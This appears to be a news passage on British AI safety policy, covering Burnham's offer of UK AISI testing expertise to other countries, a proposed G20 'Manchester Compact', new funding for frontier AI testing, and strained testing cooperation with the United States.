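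Burnham offered the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. His proposals would let independent experts check how developers manage the risks of their models. UK AISI was to publish details of possible international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami. The government also announced £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much UK AISI would receive.

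These plans could cause more friction with Washington. LBC predicted in October that the G20 presidency might become a point of contention, since Trump had said he would resist attempts to rein in AI. American officials who did not want even Britain to get a model before they did are unlikely to welcome British testers working for many other governments. But Burnham offered skills, not copies of American models or confidential findings, and the institute could share its methods without breaking a developer's trust.

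Britain kept seeking access directly from the companies. On 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. His office said he was asking AI companies to be open about risks and offering them independent evaluations by UK AISI. Its announcement did not mention CAISSI or a shared testing programme with the United States. As of 4 December 2026, no new testing agreement between the two governments seems to have appeared, nor any joint test since the assessment of Kimi K3 in July.
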